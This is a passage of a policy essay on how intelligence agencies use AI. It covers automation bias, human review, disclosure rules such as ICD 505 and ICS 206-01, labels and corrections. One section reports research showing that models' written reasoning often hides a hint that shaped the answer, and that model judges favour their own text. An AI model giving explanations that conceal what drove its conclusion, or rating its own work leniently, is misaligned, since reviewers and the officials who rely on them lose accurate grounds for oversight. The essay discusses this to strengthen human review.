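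Ellis also described the AI "coworkers" that the CIA plans to put in all its analytic platforms. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports Ellis as saying that they would help "draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards," but would not do analysts' thinking. They would also help with triage and flag trends for people to examine. Drafting key judgments is difficult to separate from thinking. Key judgments are an assessment's main conclusions, and a busy reader may read nothing else. An analyst who begins with a machine's version has to decide what is wrong with it, which is a different task from deciding what the evidence shows.

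Simple News Channel reported Ellis's promise that "human beings are the ones making key decisions." The promise doesn't specify which decisions are key. Publishing an assessment surely is one, but leaving out a report that the system ranked 400th may not be, even if that report would have changed the conclusion. The promise also doesn't require the person who decides to publish to check anything first.

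Human involvement is likely to become less direct. Ellis expects that within a decade CIA officers will manage teams of AI agents and the agency will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner," Government Executive reported. Legaltech Monitor describes this as a move from a human "in the loop," who approves each important step, to a human "on the loop," who supervises and intervenes when something looks wrong. Analysts would remain responsible under ICD 505, but they would be less likely to notice errors that look right.

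The CIA's leaders accept some risk in exchange for speed. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe: "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive." Correcting course is a reasonable strategy where mistakes come to light quickly, as when an online shop recommends the wrong shoes and customers return them. But an agency that misjudges a foreign leader's intentions may not find out for years, so it cannot rely on events to expose its errors in time.

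Some proposals would also remove the draft stage, the natural point for a reviewer to stop an assessment before it goes out. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes a model in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time. A continuously updated product would have no pause for review unless its designers built one in.

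### How well people catch a machine's errors

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports one of the largest relevant experiments. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who doubted how well NSPM-11's accountability would work, ran it with Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants received advice from either a human or an AI system and could change their answers.

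In the experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and leveled off among those who knew the most. It also depended on task difficulty and participants' self-confidence. The experiment shows who tends to follow a machine's advice, but it cannot provide an error rate for intelligence analysts, who have more training, more time and much harder questions.

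Medicine offers a closer comparison with imagery analysis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
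|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

All the radiologists could see the image and could reject the AI's suggestion, but the very experienced group still misclassified more than half of the images the AI had labeled wrongly. The study was small, and classifying mammograms involves some subjective judgment, but it shows that skilled people can fail to correct a machine's error even with the evidence in front of them.

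The middle column shows that reviewers can also replace a correct finding with a wrong one. Suppose very experienced reviewers with these success rates examine 100 images, 10 of which the system got wrong. They would correct about five of those errors but misclassify about 16 of the 90 images the system got right, leaving about 21 errors instead of 10. A real agency's rates would differ, but it needs to know how often its reviewers correct errors and how often they introduce them before it assumes that review improves accuracy.

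*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader study that pooled 106 experiments, found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. Combining the two helped when the people were better at the task than the AI. For intelligence, this suggests giving a finding to a reviewer who has information the system lacks, such as a specialist who has followed the country for ten years. A generalist without such information may add little.

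There is much less public evidence about intelligence analysts themselves. In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a research plan from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), Dreslin and Baweja (2025) concluded that nobody yet knew how analysts use the uncertainty information that AI models produce. They proposed to interview analysts at four national laboratories and show them model outputs that express uncertainty in different ways, but the paper reports no results. Interviews can reveal which format analysts prefer, but showing which format helps them catch errors would take an experiment, which Dreslin and Baweja suggest as later work.

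Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) found that people relied on AI more when tasks were complex and uncertain, but were worse at judging when to rely on it. Most strategic intelligence questions are both complex and uncertain. People's stated trust in the AI changed less than their behavior did, so an agency that surveys its analysts about trust may not notice that they have become too reliant on AI.

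Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) found that novices reported slowing down and thinking more analytically when they saw a model's uncertainty. However, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) compared words with visual displays for conveying probability and found that intelligence analysts were slightly more sensitive to the words but interpreted every format inconsistently. An uncertainty display may therefore make an analyst more careful without making clear how much weight the finding deserves.

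### Explanations from models, and models as reviewers

A reviewer who is short of time may read the model's explanation instead of the evidence. This works only if the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent.

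Developers have since replaced both models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The mechanism still concerns analysts because their questions often contain hints. An analyst might ask, "Which reports support our view that the general resigned over the budget?" The model could adopt the analyst's view from the question and then write an explanation that cites only the reports. A reviewer would see an orderly argument from evidence and no sign that the model had started with the conclusion.

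A model's explanation can still help a reviewer decide what to check. If the model cites three reports, the reviewer can open them and see whether they support the claim. The reviewer can also ask the question again in neutral terms, or suggest the opposite answer, and see whether the conclusion changes. If the conclusion changes to match the suggestion each time, the analyst should give it no weight.

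The CIA's plan to have AI compare drafts with tradecraft standards would make a model one of the reviewers. Models that judge text tend to favor text they wrote themselves. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had language models, including GPT-4, score summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries higher than others that human judges considered equally good.

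Automated tradecraft checks require judgments of quality similar to those used to evaluate news summaries, though intelligence assessments are more complex. A model that reviews its own draft may approve the draft's weaknesses. It may also mark down an analyst's blunt, accurate paragraph because it would have written the paragraph differently. Having a different model review the draft would reduce the first problem, though models trained on similar data may share blind spots. Automated checks are safest for narrow questions with a clear answer, such as whether every judgment has an endnote or whether a sentence combines likelihood with confidence.

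### Two arguments in the CIA's journal

Pfaff's June 2026 article implies that a check on the finished draft comes too late. Earlier technology gave analysts more data or faster processing, but people still did the reasoning. Pfaff argues that generative AI proposes hypotheses, summarizes evidence and helps frame the problem, and so becomes a "co-author" of the analysis. It can also contribute to the reasoning repeatedly, with more consistency and memory than a human colleague, so its influence accumulates over many assessments.

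An analyst might ask a model to list the main explanations for a troop movement. The model lists an exercise, a bluff and preparation for an attack, and the analyst carefully weighs the evidence for each. The true explanation, a mutiny, is not on the list. Every claim in the final draft may still be accurate and well sourced, so a reviewer who checks each one will find nothing wrong. To catch the omission, someone would have to think about the problem without starting from the model's list.

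Pfaff also worries about the effects on analysts and their managers. Analysts go from interpreting evidence to judging what a machine has produced, and under time pressure they may accept it uncritically. Junior analysts may have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them to think analytically. Managers have to judge the credibility of work that is partly machine-generated.

Pfaff recommends stronger requirements for dissent and devil's advocacy, combining several models with human judgment, and training analysts to recognize invented facts and overconfidence. Pfaff also recommends that agencies keep audit logs and conduct after-action reviews when AI-derived judgments lead to mistakes. These proposals would make D.6 more demanding, because an office would have to record its challenges to AI-derived judgments and could no longer satisfy the directive by having the power to reject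 them but never using it.

The article bases its argument on theories of cognition and includes no measurements of analysts at work. Its claim that AI cannot think is poorly supported, since part of the evidence is what language models reply when asked whether they can reason. The case for review does not depend on that claim, because human colleagues also influence how others frame a problem. Agencies already require analysts to consider alternatives for that reason.

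Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, divides the work that decision-makers delegate to an intelligence service into sensing, which is collecting information, and "sense-making," which is processing it.

Martin's distinction between sensing and sense-making helps show what a reviewer can check. An agency that uses a model to transcribe a phone call has delegated part of its sensing, and a linguist can compare the transcript with the recording. If the model also concludes that the caller is preparing a coup, the agency has delegated part of its sense-making. No recording can settle whether that conclusion is right, so a reviewer has to reason through the evidence again. Policymakers delegated sense-making to officers whom the agency had trained and could question, and they may not realize that some of those officers have passed part of it on to a model.

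### When review becomes a formality

The practical objection to human review is that there will be more findings than analysts can check. Suppose a system produces 2,000 findings a day and ten analysts each have four hours a day for review. They could spend only 72 seconds on each finding. If a proper check against the source takes 12 minutes, they could check only 200 a day. If the agency required them to approve all 2,000, they would approve most without a proper check.

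More layers of approval may not help much. If three reviewers each caught 60 percent of errors independently, about 6 percent would get past all three. But the second and third reviewers often read the same plausible text and know that someone has already approved it. In the worst case, they miss every error the first reviewer missed, and 40 percent get through.

Random sampling takes little work and shows roughly how often the system is wrong. Checking 200 of the 2,000 findings would catch about 10 of the 100 errors and leave the other 90 in place, but it would also show that the day's error rate was probably between 2 and 8 percent. If the rate then jumped to 15 percent, the team would find about 30 errors in its next sample and could stop using the system that day. For triage tools, the sample has to include material the system discarded, because that material may contain relevant reports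 the system missed.

Sampling works better when analysts also check all of the most important findings. Most of the 2,000 findings will never appear in an assessment. If 40 of them support that day's products, the analysts can check all 40 in eight hours and spend the remaining 32 hours on a random sample of 160. The agency can therefore review every important finding if it checks findings when analysts use them instead of when the system produces them. An office that publishes a constant stream of AI-written updates would lose this advantage, because nearly everything it produced would go to readers.

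Software can help direct reviewers' attention. Dreslin and Baweja describe an experiment in which Schaekermann and colleagues (2020) gave medical experts an assistant that highlighted cases on which experts were likely to disagree and presented arguments for the competing answers. The experts reviewed a significantly larger share of the contentious cases. Such a tool cannot flag errors in cases that nobody expects to be controversial, so it should supplement a random sample rather than replace it.

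Agencies could also test the reviewers. Airports project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A supervisor could similarly plant 20 known errors a month among the findings awaiting review. If reviewers caught only eight, the agency would know that their approval meant little. The supervisor would have to remove the planted errors that reviewers missed so that none reached an assessment.

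Agencies can also have analysts form their own view before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's recommendation, including asking for their own decision first. In the study of 199 participants, these methods reduced overreliance more than simply showing an explanation did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an agency that chooses software by user satisfaction may pick a design that reduces it less.

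The analyst could write down the main hypotheses and roughly how likely each one is before opening the AI's draft. This would address Pfaff's concern about framing, and any large difference between the two versions would show where to look harder. This method is too slow for every finding, and it does not work for patterns in huge datasets that no analyst could have found alone. It is best suited to key judgments, which are few and matter most.

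Independent judgment takes time, and agencies are adopting AI partly to save time. If AI could save an analyst 45 days a year, as estimated, an agency can decide in advance how much of that time to reserve for checking. If managers use all of it to demand more assessments, review will suffer however conscientious the analysts are. Edmondson describes the pressures of digital platforms as "structural rather than intentional," which suggests that telling people to be careful is not enough. Managers need to put review time in the production schedule and accept fewer products when that time runs out.

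Slow review also carries risks. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, warns that without radical change the intelligence community risks becoming obsolete before it realizes it. A minister or president who cannot get an answer before a meeting may ask a commercial chatbot, and no analyst will have reviewed its answer. A quick answer with its unchecked parts clearly marked may sometimes be better than a thorough one that arrives too late. These are reasons to match the depth of review to the decision and the deadline.

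AI may also make it easier to see what reviewers did. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* says that the alternatives and source biases an analyst considered are usually lost when the finished document goes out. It proposes that AI tools record each step in a searchable log that others can audit. An auditor could then see, for example, that a reviewer approved 90 findings in ten minutes. But a log cannot show whether the reviewer understood the findings, and if a model writes the account of the reasoning, that account may be no more reliable than a model's other explanations.

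Training is the response that ICD 505 supports most directly, since agencies must ensure that their staff have the AI skills their roles require. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were more prone to automation bias than people with none, so a one-hour introduction could make analysts comfortable with a tool without teaching them when to doubt it. Practice on the tool's real past errors, mixed with correct outputs so that analysts do not learn to reject everything, would probably be more useful. One question in the ethics framework is whether offices have explained that machine errors may differ from human ones. For example, a machine may produce a fluent but wrong translation of a slang term that a human translator might have flagged as unfamiliar.

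Reviewers also need the skills to do the work they review, and they learn many of those skills by writing assessments that a mentor criticizes. If AI writes the first drafts, an agency could within ten years have senior reviewers who have rarely written a draft themselves. It could prevent this by having junior analysts produce some assessments without AI, though it would lose part of the time that the tools save.

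## Telling readers that AI was used

A president or minister reading an assessment won't know what AI contributed to it, or how well that contribution held up when an analyst checked it, unless the writers disclose this. American rules require some disclosure, but the threshold depends on the material and on which document applies. The 2024 British study proposes a different threshold.

### The notification clause in ICD 505

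ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires agencies to tell recipients of "IC data," "such as through a watermark," when the intelligence community's AI "produced or substantially influenced" it (section D.6.b). Agencies may omit the notice if "operational, sources and methods protection, or security considerations prevent notification." The directive does not define "IC data" or "substantially influenced."

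On a narrow reading, "IC data" means the material that agencies pass to one another, such as intercepts, images and databases. An analyst who received a machine-translated intercept would get a notice, but the president who read the analyst's assessment would not. This reading has some support, because the clause just before D.6.b refers separately to "analysis, decisions, and outcomes," and ODNI has a different directive on data management.

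Read broadly, the term covers anything an agency sends out, including finished intelligence. The directive's classification rules use "AI output data" for whatever a model produces, which would include a paragraph of an assessment. The 2020 ethics principles, which the DNI's AI policies must follow by statute, also call for transparency toward intelligence customers. The broad reading seems better where a model wrote the text, but it is less certain where a person wrote an assessment that relies on an AI-derived finding. In that case, the reader's strongest protection is ICD 203, which calls for products to describe their methodologies.

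The most useful test of "substantial" influence is probably whether an error in the AI's contribution could change a judgment. Measuring influence by word count can understate it. If an AI system writes only the key judgment, 20 words of a 2,000-word assessment, it has written 1 percent of the text, but its effect on the reader is close to total. An office could also ask whether the assessment would have been different without the AI, but software that ranks incoming reports would nearly always meet that test, since a different ranking would have led analysts to read different reports. Almost every assessment would then carry a notice, and readers would soon ignore it.

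The clause also applies only to "IC AI." If a commercial data company used its own AI to guess the owners of 10,000 ships and sold the list to an agency, the agency could argue that no intelligence community AI had influenced the data. It could say the same of a report from an allied service.

The exceptions are broad. "Operational" considerations could arguably include even a tight deadline, although "prevent" is a fairly strict word and mere inconvenience should not qualify. Some secrecy is reasonable. For example, a leaked notice that software had translated a call in a rare dialect could reveal that the agency can process that dialect in bulk. A vaguer notice could often protect the secret, but D.6.b does not require one. It also does not require anyone to approve, record or report a decision to withhold the notice, whereas agencies must report waivers of the minimum practices within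 three days.

A reader who sees no notice cannot conclude that people did the work without AI. The AI's influence may have seemed too small to mention, or the agency may have used an exception. Agencies could reduce this problem by keeping a classified list of withheld notices for inspectors general.

Even when an agency gives notice, it only has to disclose that AI was involved, not what the system did, how often it makes mistakes or whether anyone checked the result. A watermark across a page does not show which sentences came from AI, and it disappears when someone copies a paragraph into another document.

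### AI-only analysis under the 2024 framework

The 2024 White House framework had two entries on analysis that AI produced alone. They were on different lists and had different triggers.

| | Entry on warnings | Entry on finished intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| List | Prohibited uses | High-impact uses |
| Products | Reports and intelligence analysis | Finished intelligence analysis |
| Trigger | Content "based solely on AI outputs" | AI as a "sole means" of production and dissemination |
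| Requirement | A warning to the reader | Minimum practices, such as testing and human oversight |
| Waiver | None | Up to a year, renewable |

The entry on warnings in the list of prohibited uses banned sending out AI-only analysis without "sufficient warnings" that let the reader recognize what it was, but did not ban the analysis itself. An agency could meet this requirement with one clear sentence at the top of the page. The sentence did not have to give an error rate or advice on how much weight to put on the analysis.

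The same product could meet one trigger but not the other. Suppose an analyst personally writes an assessment of a missile brigade, and the only evidence is a classifier's flags. The content arguably rests solely on AI outputs, so the reader needed a warning. But a person produced the assessment, so the high-impact presumption did not apply. Unlike the presumption, the warning requirement also covered raw reports. If AI alone produced the CIA's first AI-generated report, which dates from before April 2026, its readers should have received a warning even if the report was not finished intelligence.

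The prohibition's opening words barred agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing the listed things. This was a weakness, because an office that forgot the warning could argue that it had not intended to mislead anyone.

NSPM-11, the June 2026 White House memorandum that rescinded the framework, has no rule on labels or warnings. Unless the 2024 prohibition survives through clause D.5.b of ICD 505, the main rule on notice is now D.6.b. This clause covers far more than AI-only analysis, because it applies whenever AI substantially influenced the work. For AI-only analysis, however, it is weaker than the 2024 prohibition, because it lets an agency omit the warning for security or operational reasons and still send the product. The 2024 prohibition had no such exception, so an agency that could not safely warn its readers could not send the product.

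### Citing AI in open-source work

The most detailed American disclosure rules apply to material that is not secret. Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, which ODNI signed on December 2, 2024, sets out how agencies must carry out ICD 206, the sourcing directive. Federal News Network reported that the standard replaced a 2017 version that was not public. The earlier version did not mention AI, according to an article by Pangea Research for open-source practitioners.

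The standard covers three kinds of material. Publicly available information includes newspaper articles and social media posts that anyone can see. Commercially available information is what companies sell or license, such as satellite images. Open-source intelligence is what analysts produce from the other two to answer an intelligence question. Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer, told Federal News Network that the rules also apply to all-source assessments that cite such material.

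Pangea Research explains that ICS 206-01 treats an AI tool as a source. Just as analysts describe a human source's access and reliability, they describe an AI tool's training data, accuracy and known failures. The citation should contain enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. For a generative model, this includes the version, the prompt and any standing instructions. For software that recognizes objects in images, it includes the training data, the accuracy rate and the threshold at which the analyst accepted a match.

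Each citation also needs a source descriptor of the kind ICD 206 uses. Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a software vendor's guide to the standard, reproduces a sample descriptor for generative AI. The sample lists an invented platform, TalkXYZ, and the prompt, which begins "Generate a report on the city of Beijing" and specifies the city's history, a formal tone and citations from *National Geographic*.

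The sample is useful because it discloses a request for history in a formal tone, which would not produce a balanced account of the city today. But it omits the model version, any accuracy figure, and whether anyone checked that the *National Geographic* articles exist. A fuller descriptor for the launcher detector in the earlier example might read: "Version 4 of the launcher detector was used with an alert threshold of 0.6. It found 90 percent of launchers in desert test images and wrongly flagged 5 percent of other images. It was not tested on forest images. An imagery analyst examined every flagged image."

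The standard partly covers the ship-ownership list that D.6.b may miss. When a provider did not create the data, the citation should identify the original owner, where the data is hosted, and any enrichments or changes. A company's AI-generated guess about who owns a ship is an enrichment. But the analyst can disclose it only if the company does, and data vendors have commercial reasons not to reveal their methods.

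According to Pangea Research, a full analytic assessment needs citations with quality descriptors, while a daily media summary only has to identify where each item came from. Language models are well suited to writing such summaries, so the lighter sourcing requirement applies to products that AI may well write. The standard also calls on agencies to limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data, Federal News Network reports. That should discourage them from passing on raw AI output.

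The June rescission probably did not affect ICS 206-01. ODNI issued the standard five weeks after NSM-25, so an agency could argue that it was "associated guidance," but it updates older rules and implements a 2015 directive. ODNI lists it on its policy page beside ICD 206.

The rules are strictest where a reader could most easily check the source. If AI translates a foreign newspaper article, the analyst must cite the tool's role, and a reader can ask someone else to translate the article. ICS 206-01 does not apply if the same software translates an intercepted phone call, although few people can get the recording. The analyst then has only the general duties in ICD 206 and whatever D.6.b requires.

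### The British threshold

Hughes and colleagues think that whether to tell a decision-maker that AI was used should depend on the context and on how much it influenced the assessment's judgments. If AI played only a minor part, mentioning it could complicate the report and overload the reader. In other cases, AI's contribution is so important that an error in it could invalidate the whole assessment.

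This threshold is more practical than "substantially influenced," because an analyst can apply it by imagining that the AI-derived finding is false and asking how much of the judgment would still hold. It also covers cases where AI contributed to the judgment but wrote none of the text. But an analyst who has spent weeks on a judgment may be the person least able to imagine it without its main support, so a reviewer should apply the test too.

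Checking one source against others, the study's example of a peripheral use, is not always peripheral. If a minister's aide reports that the minister will resign, and software finds a second report that seems to agree, the analyst may raise the confidence rating from low to moderate. If the second report is actually about a different minister, that increase has no basis. Because the same task can matter much more in one assessment than in another, guidance that exempted whole categories of AI use would miss some important errors.

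Most participants in the study thought finished products would usually need to say only that AI had been used. They reasoned that the analyst has already evaluated the system's error rates and allowed for them in the judgment. This works if the analyst has done so, but a bare statement gives the reader no way to check. It also doesn't show whether AI corrected the spelling or produced the conclusion.

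Describing an AI tool at length may lead readers to give it too much weight, as one of the study's interviewees feared. A paragraph about a model trained on four million images could impress a minister more than a line about a human source "with good access," even if the human source is more reliable. Stating a limitation plainly, such as "The system has not been tested on this dialect," helps a reader more than giving the size of the training set.

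Hughes and colleagues also think a skeptical policy community may need more information about a model's limits and testing. That could reassure readers, but the amount of disclosure would then depend partly on their attitude toward AI. If ministers became enthusiastic about AI, analysts would have a reason to disclose less just when readers were most likely to trust the system too much.

### What labels do to trust

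No known experiment has tested how AI labels affect readers of intelligence. The closest evidence comes from news and social media. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labeling AI-generated content, reports that in 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so requiring everyone to disclose would not prevent the loss of trust.

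This creates a bad incentive in an intelligence agency. An analyst who wants a minister to act on a warning may fear that an AI label will weaken it. Under D.6.b, the same analyst may help decide whether the AI's influence was "substantial." A vaguer threshold makes it easier to decide in good faith that no notice is needed. Someone other than the author should make that decision for important assessments.

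Readers may also misunderstand a label. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a study in which people disliked news headlines labelled "AI-generated". The researchers thought readers took the label to mean that AI had written everything without human supervision. A minister might similarly reject an assessment that took a team a month to produce, because the label mentioned the software that translated two of its 40 sources. This mistake is less likely if the label specifies what the AI did and what people checked.

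The effect of disclosure also depends on the subject. Labels made people less willing to share political news but not other news, according to the same paper. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), which studies how people read news that AI helped to write, likewise reports that disclosure has stronger effects on political news than on lifestyle or entertainment news. Most strategic intelligence is about politics or war, so the effect on its readers could be large. However, ministers and officials know the agencies they deal with and, unlike newspaper readers, can question the people who brief them.

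*Unspectacular Feed* also describes an experiment with detailed news disclosures about the use of AI, human oversight and accountability. Readers checked sources more often but trusted the news less and were less willing to subscribe, even though they had said they preferred detail. An agency may therefore get a different answer by asking its readers what kind of label they want than by testing how labels affect them.

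A label that lowers trust can be useful if it makes readers doubt wrong findings more than right ones. Suppose an assessment contains ten AI-derived findings, eight right and two wrong. A label that makes readers doubt all ten equally does more harm than good. None of these results shows whether AI labels make readers doubt inaccurate intelligence more than accurate intelligence. To find out, researchers could give officials a mix of correct and incorrect findings, vary the labels, and count how many of each kind the officials accept.

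There is some evidence that the wording matters. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that AI-origin labels reduced belief in misleading social media posts but, on their own, had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the posts. Labels that warned of possible harm were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. In an assessment, "AI was used" resembles an origin label, while "no linguist has checked this translation" warns of a specific problem. The second is probably more useful because readers also learn what to ask about.

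The increase in source-checking is encouraging, but it may not carry over to intelligence. A newspaper reader can click on a link, while a minister has to ask an official to go back to the evidence, which will help only if the official has time and the agency has kept the original.

### Three invented cases

In the first case, software translates an intercepted call in which a general says that fuel deliveries to a border camp will stop on Friday. An analyst quotes the call and cites satellite images of trucks leaving to support a judgment that an exercise is ending.

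In the second case, a classifier scans commercial satellite images of 40 ports and flags unusual activity at one. Imagery analysts study that port and find a submarine being loaded with missiles. The assessment describes what they saw.

In the third case, a language model drafts a key judgment from 30 secret reports on a country's economy: "The government will probably devalue its currency within six months." An analyst reads the reports, agrees with the judgment, changes "six months" to "the next six months," and publishes it.

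| Case | 2024 framework (rescinded) | ICD 505, section D.6.b | ICS 206-01 | British study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | No warning | Notice to whoever receives the translation; unclear for the assessment's reader | Does not apply to a secret intercept | Label if a mistranslation could overturn the judgment |
| Classifier that prompts a search | No warning | Unclear | Cite the images, and the classifier if the product relies on its results | Probably no label |
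| AI-drafted key judgment | Probably no warning | Notice, if "IC data" includes finished products | Does not apply to the secret reports | Label if the judgment rests on the model's reasoning |

The translation should probably be labelled as AI-generated unless a linguist has checked it. If the general actually said that deliveries would *not* stop on Friday, the call supports the opposite conclusion, and the reader could not tell that from the English quotation. The label should be next to the quotation, because readers would not know from a notice at the top of the assessment which evidence to doubt. Once a linguist has checked the translation against the recording, there is little reason to mention the software to a minister, but the agency should still record its use.

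The main text does not need to label the use of the classifier if the assessment describes only the one port. The analysts used the classifier's flag to decide where to look, then confirmed the submarine themselves. If the flag had been wrong, they would have found nothing and moved on. But if the assessment adds that there was no unusual activity at the other 39 ports, that statement rests entirely on the classifier. The reader then needs to know that only software examined those images and how often it misses a submarine. A rule that treated all "AI used for triage" the same way would therefore be wrong for one of these two statements.

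The key judgment is the hardest case because two analysts could reach the same sentence in different ways. One might have written down a forecast before opening the AI draft and found that the two matched. The other might have read the draft first and then looked for reports that supported it. The British test would require a label only for the second analyst, but nobody can tell from the finished text which analyst wrote it. The analysts may also be unsure how much the draft influenced them.

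It is safer to tell readers whenever AI wrote the first version of a key judgment. The notice could read: "An AI system drafted this judgment; the analyst reviewed all 30 underlying reports." Some readers will then trust the judgment less, which is acceptable for the few sentences that a president is most likely to act on. An office can avoid this loss of trust by having analysts draft key judgments themselves and using AI only to criticize the drafts.

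The old American rule applied only to analysis produced entirely by AI, so it probably would not have required a warning to the reader in any of these cases. D.6.b does cover work that people and AI produce together, but an agency that reads "IC data" narrowly could send all three assessments to the president without mentioning AI.

### Records and recalled products

Labeling AI use helps readers when they receive an assessment. The agency also needs a record of which AI outputs went into which products, in case it later discovers that the model was faulty.

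Part of that record comes from ICD 505's traceability rule, which applies "to the maximum extent practicable." Another part comes from ODNI's ICD 206, which requires, with some exceptions, that every version of an assessment an agency sends out contain sourcing information in a form that lets people study how analysts use sources. The AI records connect a faulty model to its outputs, and the endnotes connect those outputs to the assessments that cite them.

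Suppose an agency learns in September that a translation model it used from March to May often dropped the word "not" in one dialect. The model translated 60,000 messages in that period. With good records, the agency can find the 900 in that dialect and then search the endnotes of its assessments for them. It finds that analysts cited 45 of them in 12 assessments. Linguists listen to the 45 recordings and find that four translations, used in three assessments, reversed the speaker's meaning.

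In two of the three assessments, other evidence still supports the judgment, so the agency removes the bad quotation and issues a revised version. In the third, the judgment depended on the mistranslated message, so the agency withdraws it. With only labels, the agency might know that 400 assessments from those months used machine translation, but not which 12 to check.

The search would still miss some of the damage. An analyst might have read a mistranslated message and dropped a correct hypothesis because of it, without ever citing the message. To find such cases, the agency would need a log of what analysts opened as well as what they cited. If another model summarized the bad translations, the records would have to link the summary to each message it drew on. Material that a filter wrongly excluded would not appear in any endnotes, so the agency would have to run a corrected filter over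 the old material to find it.

Tracing is also harder with language models. A system that searches a database before answering can record which documents it retrieved. But part of the answer may come from patterns the model learned in training, and nobody can reliably trace those to particular documents. A "practicable" standard therefore requires less for a model's unsourced opinion than for a translation, although the opinion may need correction more often.

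In February 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 intelligence products (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, chose the 19 after reviewing hundreds of reports from the previous decade. An internal review under the deputy director, Michael Ellis, agreed that they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. The stated reasons did not involve AI.

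The process could work for AI errors too. A review identifies the products, the agency examines them again, and the director orders a correction or a withdrawal. But the board found its 19 products by reading them, because it was looking for bias in the text. A reader cannot see a dropped "not" in a fluent translation, so reviewers would have to start with the faulty model and use the records to trace its output to the affected products.

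The announcement does not explain how the CIA informed recipients of the original versions. A correction is of little use unless it reaches them, identifies the error and makes clear whether the judgment still stands. It should also reach analysts who cited the withdrawn assessment in later work, or the error will remain in those products. ICD 505 requires agencies to respond to inaccurate AI outputs and fix poor performance, but it does not expressly require them to correct assessments already distributed.

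Agencies should keep a record of the model version, the input and the output for as long as analysts and officials can still consult the assessment. ICS 206-01 requires analysts to preserve a source for at least a year after publication if it changes quickly and helped to shape the product's conclusions, according to Pangea Research. A chatbot's answer arguably qualifies, since the same prompt may produce a different answer next month. But the CIA has made public three retracted or revised products, which it originally issued in 2015, 2020 and 2021, between four and eleven years before Ratcliffe's order. An agency that deleted its AI records after a year could not have traced a model's errors in products that old.

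## Corroborating an AI-derived finding

Readers can see from a label that AI contributed to an assessment, and an agency with good records can trace a faulty output afterwards. Before publication, an analyst can also look for corroboration, which is supporting evidence whose errors do not depend on the same data or model. No public American rule expressly requires corroboration for an AI-derived finding, and evidence that appears to corroborate the finding may only repeat the original error.

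### A duty that analysts have to infer

The policy section of ODNI's ICD 505 covers approving, testing and auditing AI, but not finding a second source. The 2024 White House framework let agencies publish analysis that rested on AI alone if they warned the reader. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum that replaced it, does not mention corroboration. The *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), which covers large general-purpose models, deals with lawful acquisition and Americans' personal information. ODNI's ethics framework includes a question about how offices independently verified their results, but the framework is only advice. Individual agencies may have stricter rules that are not public.

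AI gets no special exemption here, because ODNI's ICD 203 does not demand a second source for an agent's report or an intercept either. Its general standards still imply a good deal:

- Analysis should draw on all relevant information available, so an analyst who never searches the existing reporting on a flagged site falls short.
- Relevant intelligence and coherent reasoning should support every judgment, which a bare score from a classifier may not do.
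- If a judgment depends on the model being right about one site, the product should state that assumption.
- The product should consider plausible alternatives, such as that a suspected weapons plant makes fertilizer.

Of these texts, only ODNI's ICD 206 addresses corroboration by name. It advises that summary statements cover which sources are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting." It doesn't define "meaningfully," but the word suggests that counting endnotes is not enough.

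Together, these standards in effect require analysts to look for other evidence and report honestly what they find. The standards do not forbid basing a judgment on one AI-derived finding, provided the product makes that clear.

British officials in the study by Hughes and colleagues expected human-interpretable reporting to back up an opaque system's output before it informed a high-stakes decision. This expectation is not a rule, and the study suggests that it may change as people become more familiar with AI. It also leaves a gap, because evidence that is easy to interpret isn't necessarily independent. For example, an imagery analyst can write a clear report on a photograph that a classifier flagged, but a decoy that fooled the classifier may fool the analyst too.

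### What makes support independent

To judge whether a second piece of evidence is independent, an analyst can assume that the first is wrong and ask whether the second is then more likely to be wrong as well. For example, if a classifier flagged a paint factory because its cooling towers resemble those of a known weapons plant, the analyst would ask whether the same resemblance could have produced the second piece of evidence.

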